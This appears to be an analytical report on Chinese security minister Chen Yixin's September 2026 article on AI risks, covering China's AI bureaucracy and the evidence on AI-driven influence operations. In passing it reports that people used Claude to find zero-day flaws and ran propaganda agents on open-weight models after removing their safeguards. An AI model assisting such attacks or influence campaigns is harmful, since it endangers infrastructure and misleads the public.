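# China's Ministry of State Security on frontier AI risk, its call for tighter oversight, and the American contrast

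## Who in China speaks and decides on the risks of AI?

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's civilian intelligence and security service. It gathers intelligence abroad, hunts foreign spies at home and protects what Chinese officials call political security, meaning the rule of the Communist Party. In September 2026 its minister, Chen Yixin, published an article under his own name on the dangers of artificial intelligence. He called for a national system to prevent and control them, as China Daily reported in *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The United States, home to the models that worry the ministry most, has described similar dangers in different terms and handled them through different institutions.

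An internet regulator, a standards committee, two economic agencies and the Party leadership all have more influence over Chinese AI policy than the ministry does. How much Chen's warning matters depends a good deal on his ministry's standing among them.

### The ministry and its minister

China's leaders created the ministry in 1983 by merging the police ministry's counter-intelligence department with the Party's Central Investigation Department, partly because they feared that opening the economy to foreigners would let in spies. *Counter-Espionage and State Security* (Greitens, 2025) stresses that the ministry began as a domestic agency and has kept that focus, although Americans know it mainly for hacking. Analysts link it to Salt Typhoon, the group that broke into large US telecommunications companies. Nobody outside the ministry knows how big it is. Published estimates range from 600,000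 to 800,000 people, and the higher one comes from an anonymous FBI official.

The MSS is formally a ministry of the State Council, China's cabinet, but in practice it answers to the Party. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, describes it as reporting to the Party's top political-legal commission, which supervises the security services and the courts. Chen Wenqing, a Politburo member, heads the commission, according to Xinhua's *Senior CPC official to attend 6th China-Germany security dialogue* (2026). He was minister of state security before Chen Yixin. Local state security bureaus used to answer partly to provincial leaders, but reforms in 2016 and 2017 transferred that control to higher levels of the ministry.

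Chen Yixin, minister of state security since 2022, made his career in the Party rather than in intelligence. He has a degree in physics, was a senior aide to Xi Jinping when Xi ran Zhejiang province in the 2000s, and later led the Party in Wuhan. From 2018 he was secretary-general of the political-legal commission, where he directed a campaign to enforce discipline and loyalty in the security apparatus, including the MSS. He signs the September article first as secretary of the ministry's Party committee and then as minister, according to the translation in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026).

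The ministry said nothing in public for most of its history. For decades, the only visible sign that it existed was a name plaque on a gate near Tiananmen Square, according to the South China Morning Post's *Why China's top spy agency is stepping out of the shadows*. It still had no public website in 2023, Lau noted in *China spy agency's social media debut calls for 'all members of society'*. On 31 July 2023, it opened an account on WeChat, a messaging app with more than a billion users, and used its first post to ask the whole of society to help catch spies. A broader counter-espionage law had just come into force, and two months earlier Xi had told a meeting of the Party's national security commission that the public needed more education on the subject.

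The account carried almost 40 articles and commentaries in September 2023, some of them about relations with the United States. The South China Morning Post's *China spy agency widens remit as well as reach* reported that observers wondered whether the ministry was moving into other agencies' areas of responsibility. The account has since run a comic series for young readers and instructions for reporting suspected spies. In March 2025 it published the names, photographs, birthdates and identity numbers of four Taiwanese whom the ministry accused of cyber operations (Uren, 2025). The Jamestown Foundation's *MSS Sensationalizes National Security Awareness* sees two aims in the account's output: to teach citizens about threats, while conveying a good deal of suspicion of foreigners, and to make a feared and opaque agency look professional.

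The ministry's posts are sometimes at odds with what the rest of the government is saying. In March 2024, while Premier Li Qiang was telling foreign executives at a forum in Beijing that China was open for business, the ministry warned on WeChat that foreign consultancies could be a cover for espionage. Greitens suggests that either the economic and security bureaucracies coordinate poorly or the ministry is willing to contradict other officials in public, but does not choose between the two. Under either explanation, a warning from the ministry is weak evidence of what the government as a whole has decided.

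### The bodies that write the rules

The Politburo, a group of two dozen senior Party officials under Xi, is at the top. It sets direction but does not draft regulations. At its study sessions, an expert lectures the members and Xi gives a speech. Outsiders watch these sessions because the choice of subject can show what the leadership cares about. In April 2025, the Politburo held its first session on AI since 2018, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

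Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* finds that almost all of China's AI regulations have come from lower-level bodies, namely the ministries, the planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC matters most to a company with a model to release. It regulates the internet and data, and it has led the writing and enforcement of binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content. It is also a Party organ. The office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission uses the name "Cyberspace Administration" when it acts as a public regulator. Xi once chaired that commission, and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now does. The CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*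 (2026). As these Party ties would suggest, the CAC spent its first years of AI regulation mostly on political content. By Sheehan's account, it has turned to AI-enabled cyberattacks, psychological harm and AI agents as well only in about the last two years.

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under the CAC and supplies much of its technical thinking. It writes standards and guidance with experts from state institutes, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. It can give developers detailed advice but has no power to fine them.

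Two economic agencies help make the rules. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes the use of AI in industry, co-signs the CAC's regulations and does much of the technical work behind them. It can also take the lead, as it did in April 2026 when it and nine other bodies issued measures on the ethical review of AI research, which Geopolitechs describes in *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy, apparently received the job of coordinating AI policy across the ministries after ChatGPT appeared and the gap with the United States alarmed the leadership. No one announced this role, but Sheehan infers it partly from conversations and partly from the NDRC's place as second signatory on the important regulations since mid-2023.

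The police ministry enforces network security rules and pursues cybercrime. Sheehan's summary of agency roles mentions the MSS in a single clause, as the intelligence service that takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities. The MSS's own rule-making is in counter-espionage. After the legislature broadened the counter-espionage law in 2023, Chen told state security agencies to start amending the rules that implement it, according to the South China Morning Post's *China needs to 'proactively defend' against spies, state security minister says*. On AI, the MSS can therefore warn, test, investigate and press its case with regulators.

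It is hard to know how effectively the ministry presses that case. A minister who once worked alongside Xi may have more influence than an organisation chart suggests, and Sheehan concedes that turf wars inside the Chinese bureaucracy are "really hard to understand from the outside". The Asia Society shows that no Chinese body yet combines the skill to evaluate the most advanced models with the authority to act on the results, which leaves room for several agencies to claim responsibility for AI risk.

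### The vocabulary

Some of the confusion about Chinese statements on AI comes from translation. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a document on "AI safety" may cover runaway systems, hacking and forbidden political speech. *Guojia anquan*, the phrase in the ministry's name, can be translated as "state security" or "national security".

The Chinese government set out its official definition of national security in May 2025 in *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025), the country's first white paper on the subject, according to Xinhua (2025). The definition is based on the holistic approach to national security, which Xi proposed in April 2014 and which treats security as a connected whole that extends beyond military and intelligence work. The white paper lists twenty domains, from the military and finance to food, the deep sea and the polar regions,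 with artificial intelligence and data at the end, and adds that the list will change as the country develops. The government denies that this is "over-securitization", though few subjects seem to fall outside such a broad and open list.

The doctrine gives the domains unequal weight, taking the people's safety as its purpose and political security as its root. The white paper defines political security as "the security of state power and political systems", which for China means keeping the Communist Party in power and preserving the socialist system. A later passage adds the official ideology. The important instruction for AI is that officials must look at every other domain from the standpoint of political stability and "prevent nonpolitical risks from evolving into political threats". Under this instruction, a wave of fabricated news or layoffs would count as a security problem if it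 might turn people against the Party.

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of ability at the time, so the models that qualify change every few months. An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or using websites, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. AI Safety in China reported that one agent program, OpenClaw, spread so fast in China in early 2026 that several government agencies issued warnings about it. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Chinese companies are among the main publishers of such models.

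### How much a document weighs

Chinese statements about AI differ greatly in force, but headlines abroad often present an article or a set of recommendations as a new law.

| Document | Who issues it | Legal force | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed article | An official, in a Party or state journal | None | Chen Yixin's article, September 2026 |
| Leader's speech | Xi or another top leader | None, but officials treat it as direction | Xi's speech to the Politburo study session, April 2025 |
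| Guidance | TC260, or several agencies together | None of its own | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 |
| Standard | National standards bodies, on AI safety chiefly TC260 | Mandatory or voluntary, depending on the standard | Standards for labelling AI-generated content |
| Departmental rule | The CAC, MIIT, the NDRC and other ministries | Binding | Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023 |
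| Law | The national legislature | Binding, and above any departmental rule | Cybersecurity Law, with an AI clause added in 2025 |

The table is ordered by legal force, which differs from political weight. Ministries build their plans around what Xi says, even though no court would enforce a speech, and Chen begins his article by citing Xi's instructions on AI and telling officials to study them.

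Policy documents can also lead to stronger ones. TC260 published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. Four months later it released a draft plan for the standards needed to implement the framework, and by autumn 2025 some of those standards, on labelling, were in effect. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) compare the framework to voluntary risk guidance from NIST, the American standards institute, and expect China to turn its version into binding requirements much faster. Geopolitechs, in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, interprets the yearly updates as the CAC's way of keeping its influence without rushing out new binding law. TC260's non-binding guidance is therefore worth developers' attention, though a minister's article may not be.

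A document's title is a poor guide to its legal force. The "interim" measures on generative AI bind companies as fully as any other departmental rule. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued a joint document on AI agents. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* calls it "implementation guidelines", while Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) calls it "high-level opinions" that prepare the way for regulation. Only the first label might lead a reader to expect detailed duties.

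China has no comprehensive law on AI. Regulators have preferred narrow rules for particular technologies, which rest on general laws about cybersecurity, data and personal information. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls this a "small-incision" approach. The "AI Model Law" that sometimes appears in English-language discussion is a proposal by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. It has influence among experts but no official standing.

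### Reading a minister's signed article

Chen times his articles to annual security events, so the date of the latest one is not a sign of sudden alarm in Beijing. He usually publishes in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, on 15 April, National Security Education Day. He has also written for the CAC's magazine, most recently in September 2025 and September 2026, around the regulator's annual cybersecurity week.

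Chen's regular articles are fair evidence that AI has risen on the minister's agenda. An early piece for the CAC's magazine, which Liu covered in *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure*, listed AI as a tool of "cognitive warfare" among many cyber dangers, and Chen considered online rumours the most prevalent. His April 2025 article in *Qiushi* had one paragraph on technology, and AI was the only technology it named. That September he called foreign efforts to hold back China's cyber industry the greatest external risk to its cybersecurity, as Jiang reported in *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (2025). In April 2026 he listed the technology contest between great powers as one of six threats, according to Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026). Five months later he devoted a whole article to AI. The CAC's decision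 to print it suggests at least that the regulator had no objection.

It is much weaker evidence of how Chen ranks the dangers. He puts the threat to political, institutional and ideological security first, but Greitens quotes nearly the same list, also starting with political security, from Chen's April 2024 *Qiushi* article, which was not specifically about AI. Doctrine requires that order, so any minister of state security would have begun there, whatever he privately thought of AI.

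The article also does not oblige companies to do anything or commit the CAC, MIIT or the NDRC to a rule. Those agencies must also consider growth, and Sheehan and Singer judged in late 2025 that China still gave more weight to developing AI than to its risks, in practice as well as in rhetoric. The ministry itself may be promoting AI development while warning about its risks. *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026), a news agency story carried by the Deccan Chronicle in November, reported that the MSS had set up a working group under Chen to obtain advanced AI chips, partly by helping Chinese companies smuggle them in. The story is not an official statement, but if it is right, Chen signed the warning and was also in charge of getting China the hardware to build more powerful models.

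## What did the minister of state security write about AI in September 2026?

Chen Yixin opens his article with the rivalry between great powers, then explains at length why China must develop AI, and only then discusses its dangers. The CAC's magazine, *China Cyberspace*, released the text through its WeChat account on Sunday 13 September, according to *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026). The Caixin news site (财新网) reprinted it just before eleven that night as *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026).

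In Cowhig's translation, the title calls for efforts to "Comprehensively Build a Strong Security Barrier" for AI and to promote the technology's "sound and orderly development". The second phrase comes from Xi, who used almost the same words when he led the Politburo's study session on AI in April 2025, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). Foreign headlines reported the warning but omitted the call for development.

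### Rivalry first, then Xi's guidance

Chen opens by calling AI the chief field in which countries now compete over technology, and new ground for the strategic contest between the great powers. He then quotes Xi on the need to improve AI regulation and "firmly retain the initiative" in both developing and governing the technology. Chen's description of AI is partly a stock phrase that he had earlier applied to cyberspace. In September 2025, he wrote in the same magazine that cyberspace was "a new strategic high ground and battlefield for major powers", as quoted by China Daily.

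Next Chen asks officials to study eight aspects of Xi's thinking on AI, starting with the technology's strategic position. He writes that AI drives progress in many other fields, so China must treat it as a strategic industry and build it into the country's overall development plans. He adds that whoever seizes the opportunities such industries offer "will grasp the pulse of the times".

His second policy point is that China should use its "new system" for mobilising resources nationwide, by which the state directs money, laboratories and companies towards a chosen goal. It should also rely on itself and put practical applications first. Nearly all of this repeats what Xi told the Politburo in April 2025. Innovation is to be the main driving force and security the "baseline requirement", meaning a minimum that developers have to meet. This is a weaker demand than putting security first. The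 minister of state security therefore accepts, at least on paper, that China should move fast, though he could hardly disagree while expounding Xi's views.

Chen's third point, on values, is that AI should serve the well-being of all humanity, develop in a beneficial, safe and fair way, and help with pressing problems in education and healthcare. All three points could also have appeared in an article by the minister of industry.

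The passage matters because Chen's officials have to carry out the whole article, and an official who reads it from the top learns first that AI is a prize that China must not lose. Caixin's summary above its reprint also ties the article to the fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030, and to the plan's reforms of the national security system. Chen had already set out his ministry's priorities for the same years in *Study Times*, a Party journal. They included opposing Taiwan independence, curbing the theft of technology, stepping up work against spies, and protecting China's trade routes and interests overseas, according to StratNews Global's *China’s Intelligence Chief Outlines Hardline Five-Year Security Plan*.

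### Six risks, most of them with a foreign culprit

Chen introduces the dangers by saying that China must see the opportunities and get ahead, and also recognise the risks and hold the line. 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, carries the six paragraphs that follow in full. Each heading puts an adverb before a verb and its object. AI "systemically" affects political security, "disruptively" upgrades cyberattack and defence, and "fundamentally" changes warfare. Chinese officials like matched headings, so the adverbs do not rank the risks by severity.

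In the first paragraph, Chen writes that hostile forces use deepfakes, AI-written text and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply, and that this directly threatens China's political, institutional and ideological security. In the second, he cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that AI is making it much easier to find software flaws and build malicious programs, endangering China's critical infrastructure. In the third, he accuses foreign intelligence agencies of using AI to collect secrets in bulk, and criticises Chinese users who put sensitive data into foreign AI products.

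The remaining items on the list are foreign technology controls, social governance and warfare. Foreign or hostile actors do most of the harm in Chen's account. Even his example of AI in warfare is a conflict in which the United States and Israel were fighting Iran. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes him as seeing AI mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry. That summary fits five of the six paragraphs, but not the one on social governance.

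### Technology controls and closed ecosystems

Chen's concern about technology controls is that China will get too little AI. He says certain countries have built a lead in basic theory, model design and computing power, and use it to hold others back in the name of "safeguarding national security". He lists four methods: drawing up entity lists, imposing technology controls, monopolising industry standards and building closed-source ecosystems. An entity list names foreign organisations that cannot buy certain technology without a licence. In a closed-source ecosystem, developers keep their models' parameters and code private and sell only access.

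Chen writes that these methods together stop other countries from importing advanced equipment and improving their own ability to innovate. He says they also split the global supply chain and make the industry's development more uneven. He does not name the United States here, though he does when he writes about cyberattacks and war. Few Chinese readers would need the name, since the Entity List is the US Commerce Department's best-known tool for restricting exports to particular companies.

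Chen attributes all four methods, including closed models, to countries, so an American company's way of making money appears as part of a state effort to contain China. Governments impose entity lists and export controls, but a closed model is usually a company's commercial choice. Anthropic and OpenAI would have reasons to keep their parameters private even if Washington had no policy on it.

The complaint also suits Chinese industry. Chinese laboratories are now leading advocates of open-weight models, and Martin notes that analysts see this partly as a way to spread Chinese technology and influence technical standards abroad. Chen's article also calls AI an "international public good" and says it should help the Global South close an "intelligence gap". On the day the article came out, Xi made five proposals to the BRICS group of emerging economies, including one on open-source and widely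 shared AI, according to a headline on Caixin's website.

Chen is warier of open software at home. In his paragraph on data leaks, he complains that open-source agent tools such as "Lobster", the Chinese nickname for OpenClaw, have structural flaws that let outsiders take remote control of a device. The two positions are compatible, since a program can be free for everyone to use and still be insecure. But he is defending China's access to technology rather than openness in general.

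Xi had already objected to controls of this sort. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 17 July 2026, he urged countries to oppose efforts to stretch the concept of national security in AI or to put one country's security above that of others, according to 新华网's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a commentary on Xinhua's website. The charge is awkward coming from Chen, because his own doctrine of national security covers food, finance and the deep sea, and later in this article he treats biased algorithms as a security matter. He could answer that China applies its broad definition at home, while American export controls affect other countries' industries. That answer is partly persuasive, but China's definition also affects foreign companies that do business there.

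Chen's complaint about the controls is probably sincere. If the November news agency report about the ministry's chip-smuggling group is right, his ministry was putting real effort into getting around them.

### Algorithms and social governance

"Social governance" is the official Chinese term for the way the authorities keep order and manage everyday public life. This is the only part of the list without an enemy in it. Chen writes that AI brings a great deal of uncertainty to governance and public order, and his examples would be familiar to anyone who has read Western work on AI ethics:

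- An algorithm may be a "black box", whose reasoning nobody can follow, and someone may "poison" the data that a model learns from. Either could magnify prejudices that society already has.
- The misuse of personal information may cause a crisis of trust among users.
- When a system makes decisions automatically, it is hard to establish who is responsible for them.

More strikingly, Chen writes that AI has developed so fast that it has broken through the traditional framework for governing technology. He says existing laws, ethical principles and governance mechanisms repeatedly fall behind in practice, and that effective constraints are difficult to build. The criticism appeared in the regulator's magazine three years after the CAC's generative AI rules took effect. Chen does not identify a rule that has failed or an agency at fault, which may have made the criticism easier to print. China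 Daily used this point for the line beneath its headline, whereas Stan, Martin and Bloomberg led with the American models or with political stability.

Chen also does not say whose algorithms he means. According to Cowhig's summary, the State Council's 2025 "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through the economy and the state covers government services, city management, public safety and law enforcement. Chinese public bodies will therefore make many of the automated decisions that raise the problem of responsibility. If a city's software wrongly flagged a resident as a risk, the resident would have good reason to ask who was responsible for the mistake. Chen, however, presents bias and the misuse of data as threats to order and public trust, and says little about the people harmed by bad decisions.

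This part of the article best supports the view that Chen worries about AI itself as well as about what foreigners do with it, but it is also the vaguest part. He cites no case of an algorithm treating people unfairly, although Chinese regulators have been writing rules on recommendation algorithms for years.

### AI in warfare

Chen treats military AI as a competition. He writes that AI is carrying warfare into an "intelligentised" age, in which the side whose algorithms perceive more finely, judge more accurately and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield. As evidence, he cites the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, where he says armed forces used AI to combine intelligence from different sources, help commanders decide, recognise targets, support combat and shape what people believed. He concludes that AI is moving from a supporting role on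 the battlefield to a "key role".

He gives each of these uses a label but does not name a weapon, a strike or a result. He also does not discuss the usual objections to military AI: that software may pick the wrong target, that weapons may fire without a human decision, or that machines on both sides may escalate a crisis faster than leaders can stop it. The danger he describes is that an opponent will have better algorithms, which implies that China needs more military AI.

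Chen had already made much of this argument in an April 2026 article for *Qiushi*. In that article, he described fierce competition among major powers for strategic minerals, straits and energy, and growing risks of energy crises and financial shocks. MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) reported that he also presented military AI as a key front in the technology contest. Trivium China took the article as a sign that the Iran conflict had badly alarmed Beijing. In September, he again wrote about AI in warfare but did not mention minerals or straits.

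According to China Daily's summary, Chen ends the article by calling for closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, more research on chips and software, and faster work on specific AI laws. He also promises to oppose "hegemonism and technological barriers" and to work for fair and open international rules.

### How the list has changed since 2023

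In his September 2023 article on cyber dangers, Chen listed AI-driven "cognitive warfare", meaning attempts to manipulate how people think, alongside cyberattacks, data leaks and disinformation. Liu reported that Chen feared dire effects on transport, energy, finance and communications. The South China Morning Post reported that Chen also called for security work to use big data, blockchain and AI against threats, in another article that year for a China Law Society magazine.

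The ministry published its own list of AI dangers in November 2023. It covered data leaks, cyberattacks, data manipulation, and effects on the economy and the military, according to Cai in *China's spy agency warns of national security threats from AI technology*. The ministry also called for tighter laws, international governance and action against crime. Global Times' *Chinese authority warns AI may greatly alter national security landscape* (2023) quoted its view that hidden risks from AI would very likely change China's security situation profoundly in the near future. Together, the two lists from autumn 2023 contained early versions of four of the six dangers Chen set out in 2026.

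Chen then wrote little about AI for a while, giving it one paragraph in *Qiushi* in April 2025 and a passing mention that September in an article largely about strengthening China's cybersecurity. In the September article, he named foreign suppression as the greatest external risk and accused certain countries of forming alliances, monopolising rules and "exploiting their first-mover advantage to establish cyber hegemony", as Jiang reported. His 2026 paragraph on technology controls makes the same argument about AI, again citing an early lead and a monopoly over rules.

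| Danger | Earlier statements | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False information and cognitive warfare | September 2023: AI is one tool among several | AI directly threatens political, institutional and ideological security | Grew |
| Cyberattacks | September 2023: a risk to infrastructure; November 2023: AI could assist them | Two American models mark a new phase | Grew |
| Spying and data leaks | On both lists in autumn 2023 | AI-assisted collection, foreign AI products and insecure agents | Stayed, with new examples |
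| Foreign technology controls | September 2025: greatest external risk to cybersecurity | The same complaint about AI | Stayed, applied to AI |
| Algorithms in social governance | November 2023: data manipulation only | Bias, misuse of data, unclear responsibility and outdated law | New as a separate risk |
| AI in warfare | November 2023: listed; April 2026: a key front | A separate risk, with the Iran conflict as evidence | Grew |
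| Harm to the economy | November 2023: listed | No separate risk | Dropped |

Some of this growth comes from the change of subject, since an article about AI has room for more AI dangers than one about cybersecurity. Press accounts of the earlier articles are also short, so those articles may have briefly mentioned dangers that look new. The clearest changes are in cyberattacks and warfare, where Chen could point to particular models and a particular conflict, while in 2023 the ministry was mostly describing what AI might do.

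The new heading, social governance, is the furthest from the ministry's traditional work of catching spies. Observers had wondered in 2023 whether the ministry was moving into other agencies' territory, and the paragraph under this heading would fit that suspicion. A simpler explanation is that Chen was writing a general survey of AI risks, which has to mention bias and accountability.

### How detailed is the warning, and what is missing?

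The Bloomberg story in Business Standard calls the article "one of Beijing's most detailed warnings yet about AI". That description is reasonable when the article is compared with other statements by senior Chinese security officials. Chen covers six areas, names two foreign models and outlines how each harm would come about. His earlier articles and the ministry's 2023 list were less detailed.

It is too generous if "Beijing" means the Chinese state as a whole. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is devoted to classifying and countering AI risks, and the CAC released its third version the day after Chen's article appeared. The article shows what the ministry worries about, but Chen offers too little evidence for readers to check whether those worries are in proportion. The only statistics in the six paragraphs are that China had more than 500 million users of AI products by June 2026,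 and that models there were processing over 140 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. Both figures measure use, not harm. Stan points out that Chen gives no example of an attack.

Chen's six dangers leave out several that feature heavily in debates elsewhere, including mass unemployment, the use of AI to make biological weapons, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it. His remark about responsibility for automated decisions is the closest he comes to discussing loss of control. Other Chinese authorities have addressed it more directly. Xi said in July that AI must always remain under human control, and the CAC's new framework treats loss of control as a core risk, according to Martin. Chen may have left the subject to the technical agencies, or a counter-intelligence service may be less interested in it than in what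 foreign governments do.

Chen also makes no mention of calls by Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down, Bloomberg noted. On the Saturday of that same weekend, Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei had published an essay saying that AI's abilities were advancing faster than its safeguards and proposing coordination between companies, the United States and other democracies. Bloomberg found no sign that anyone had coordinated the timing. A minister's magazine article would normally be finished well before publication, so the omission is probably weak evidence of Chen's view of the proposal, which, as reported, was in any case meant for democracies.

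The largest omission is China's own conduct. In the six paragraphs, Chen names no Chinese model or company as a source of danger and says nothing about the Chinese military's use of AI. Martin observes that Chen also does not address AI in China's offensive cyber operations. Western researchers in government and industry have attributed many such operations to Beijing, but it routinely denies them, so no one would expect a minister to discuss them in print.

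Some evidence suggests that the omission matters. Earlier in 2026, Martin's outlet, Recorded Future News, reported on leaked technical documents that appeared to describe a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on the critical infrastructure of neighbouring countries. The platform might also be used to train AI to help with such attacks. If the documents are genuine, Chinese agencies were preparing for the kind of attacks on other countries that Chen fears from the United States.

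A few days before the article, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to run an "autonomous vulnerability research program" and had found several zero-day flaws (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. This case is weaker evidence about the state, but it complicates Chen's picture of American models as a foreign weapon.

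## Why does the ministry see AI as a threat to Communist Party rule?

Chen makes his whole case that AI endangers Party rule in one long sentence about cheaply made political rumours. In the Chinese text that 金融界 carried, he accuses both people "with ulterior motives" and "hostile forces" of spreading "harmful information", stirring up antagonism and waging "public opinion warfare" and "cognitive warfare" against China.

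Chen's sentence combines several claims, some much easier to support than others. For it to be true, AI must make political content easy to produce, automated accounts must spread it to a large public, and enough of those people must change their minds or behaviour to matter to a state of 1.4 billion. Chen asserts all of this without naming a rumour, a date, a country or an organisation.

His two kinds of warfare overlap. Public opinion warfare is a struggle over which account of events people hear, and cognitive warfare is a struggle over how they think about those events. By using these terms, he treats what people read on their phones as an enemy attack, and therefore as a matter for a security ministry.

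### Three kinds of security

Chen does not explain how political, institutional and ideological security differ, and the official definition of political security overlaps with the other two. Roughly, political security is about who rules, institutional security is about the system through which the Party rules, and ideological security is about the beliefs that justify its rule.

For example, a faked recording of top leaders quarrelling would mainly threaten political security. A wave of posts calling for independent courts would threaten institutional security, and a wave of posts mocking Marxism would threaten ideological security. Chen's phrase "harmful information" is broad enough to cover such posts even if they are sincere opinions.

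Zhang Yanhua and Xu Fan of the China University of Mining and Technology develop the idea in more detail in *人工智能影响政治安全的逻辑及其风险治理*, dividing the risk into threats to cyber sovereignty, ideology and political institutions. They expect AI to cause more conflict between states over control of the internet, distance some groups of users from the mainstream ideology, and weaken the public's identification with the political system. They attribute part of the problem to a failure of gatekeeping and want human reviewers to check what recommendation algorithms promote.

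In Zhang and Xu's account, an algorithm that shows people more of what they already click on could draw them away from official ideology without anyone intending it. Chen's sentence on political security mentions only hostile people. Zhang and Xu also think AI can strengthen political security by helping officials govern and track how their policies are working.

### Is the content cheap, and can software spread it?

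Chen's point about cost is well supported. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, although she leaves open whether they influence public opinion. Cowhig, introducing his translation of Chen's article, describes the danger as persuasive machine-written discourse that varies from one speaker to the next and passes for human. The variation makes detection harder, because moderators can easily spot a thousand accounts that all post the same sentence.

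AI companies have published many examples. OpenAI said it had disrupted ten malicious operations in three months, four of them probably from China, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two more Chinese groups. One group posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. Its operators probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. They also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage exchanges on several platforms.

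The other group ordered short comments in bulk and cartoons attacking US tariffs, with instructions to show President Trump but never Xi. One of its users called the accounts a "water army", the common Chinese term for coordinated commenters who flood a discussion. Chen uses the term "intelligent water army" for the automated accounts of China's enemies.

Software can now do more of the distribution too. US officials and security researchers told reporters that Iran, China and groups in Israel had each used AI agents to run influence campaigns with very little human help, according to ChinaTechNews' *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026). Working on their own, hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Facebook, X, TikTok and Instagram and filled them with false posts. The operators built the agents on Chinese open-weight models, in most cases after turning off the safeguards. The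 officials, who spoke anonymously, called the campaigns crude, but the campaigns show that the automated accounts Chen describes are already possible.

Most of this evidence comes from American companies and officials. OpenAI can see what its own users do, so it finds operations that use ChatGPT but can miss those that don't. It also has an interest in the subject. Its June report promotes "democratic AI", and the tariff group was connected to accounts spreading false claims about OpenAI. The shortage of published reports of operations against China therefore does not prove that there are none. But Chen leads a large intelligence service, and if it has caught such an operation, his article would have been a natural place to mention it.

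### How many people see it?

The argument starts to weaken when it comes to the operations' reach. OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for activity that stays on a single platform, to six. It put the two Chinese groups in the lowest category because most of their posts drew little or no reaction.

A much larger Chinese effort did little better with the general public. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked the model to polish status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The reports mentioned 300 operators in one province, similar teams elsewhere, thousands of fake accounts and more than a hundred tactics. In one update, the user recorded that a single unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts,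 about 0.3%, received over 300 shares or comments.

The same user had asked ChatGPT to help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, after she criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user returned with a report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI then searched for the campaign's hashtags. The most popular YouTube video it found had four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108. Those figures may miss some of the audience, because platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, by the user's own count.

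Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the research firm Graphika found accounts posing as American voters on X. It tied them to Spamouflage, a long-running network that Meta has attributed to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. Darren Linvill, who tracks the network at Clemson University, saw "no chance it tips the balance in any real political conversation", because its operators are bad at imitating Americans (Tang, 2026, *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*).

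Language and local knowledge are smaller obstacles in Taiwan. China allegedly used AI-made personas to push pro-Beijing views before the island's local elections in late November 2026, with increasingly sophisticated tactics, according to Webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026), relaying a New York Times report on Vanderbilt University research. Better tactics do not necessarily bring a larger audience. Still, Taiwan is a closer parallel to Chen's fear than the United States is, because a Mandarin-speaking operator who wanted to unsettle people in China would also have few problems with the language.

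Some operations do reach a wide audience, and Russian ones are the clearest examples in OpenAI's February report. One operator wrote articles under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, a scholar who apparently does not exist, and placed them on African news sites. OpenAI rated that operation at the low end of category four. Another user, with links to the Russian network Rybar, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and six of them appeared on six different X accounts. Their views ranged from 57, on an account with 827 followers, to over 150,000, on an account with more than 600,000 followers.

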